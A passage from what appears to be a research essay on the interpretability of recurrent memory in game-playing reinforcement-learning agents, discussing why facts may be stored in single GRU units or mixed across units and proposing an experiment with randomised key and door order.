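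Small agents also have spare capacity. The Doom agent has 128 entries and only a few events to remember, so it has little need to store several facts in one entry. Longer training may separate facts further, as when the Capture the Flag agent's information about its teammate became concentrated in one neuron.

Other factors favour mixing information across units. The layers that read the memory can use any weighted sum, and the reward doesn't depend on whether each unit carries a single variable. Many neurons in language and image models pass on little or nothing when their input is negative, which gives each neuron's own axis a special role. That role is weaker in a GRU, whose entries run from −1 to 1 and treat both signs alike. Wider layers may also spread information over more units, which is one explanation for why Jiang and colleagues found lower formula scores in them.

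The training levels probably matter too. A language model's training text mentions keys and doors in millions of different contexts, but a maze agent may never see a door without having seen the key shortly before. If two facts nearly always change together, the agent gains nothing by storing them separately, and a unit that mixes them will seem to track only one in every normal episode. A researcher could test this by training a second agent on levels where the key and the door appear in random order, then comparing the real units with randomly rotated ones in both agents.
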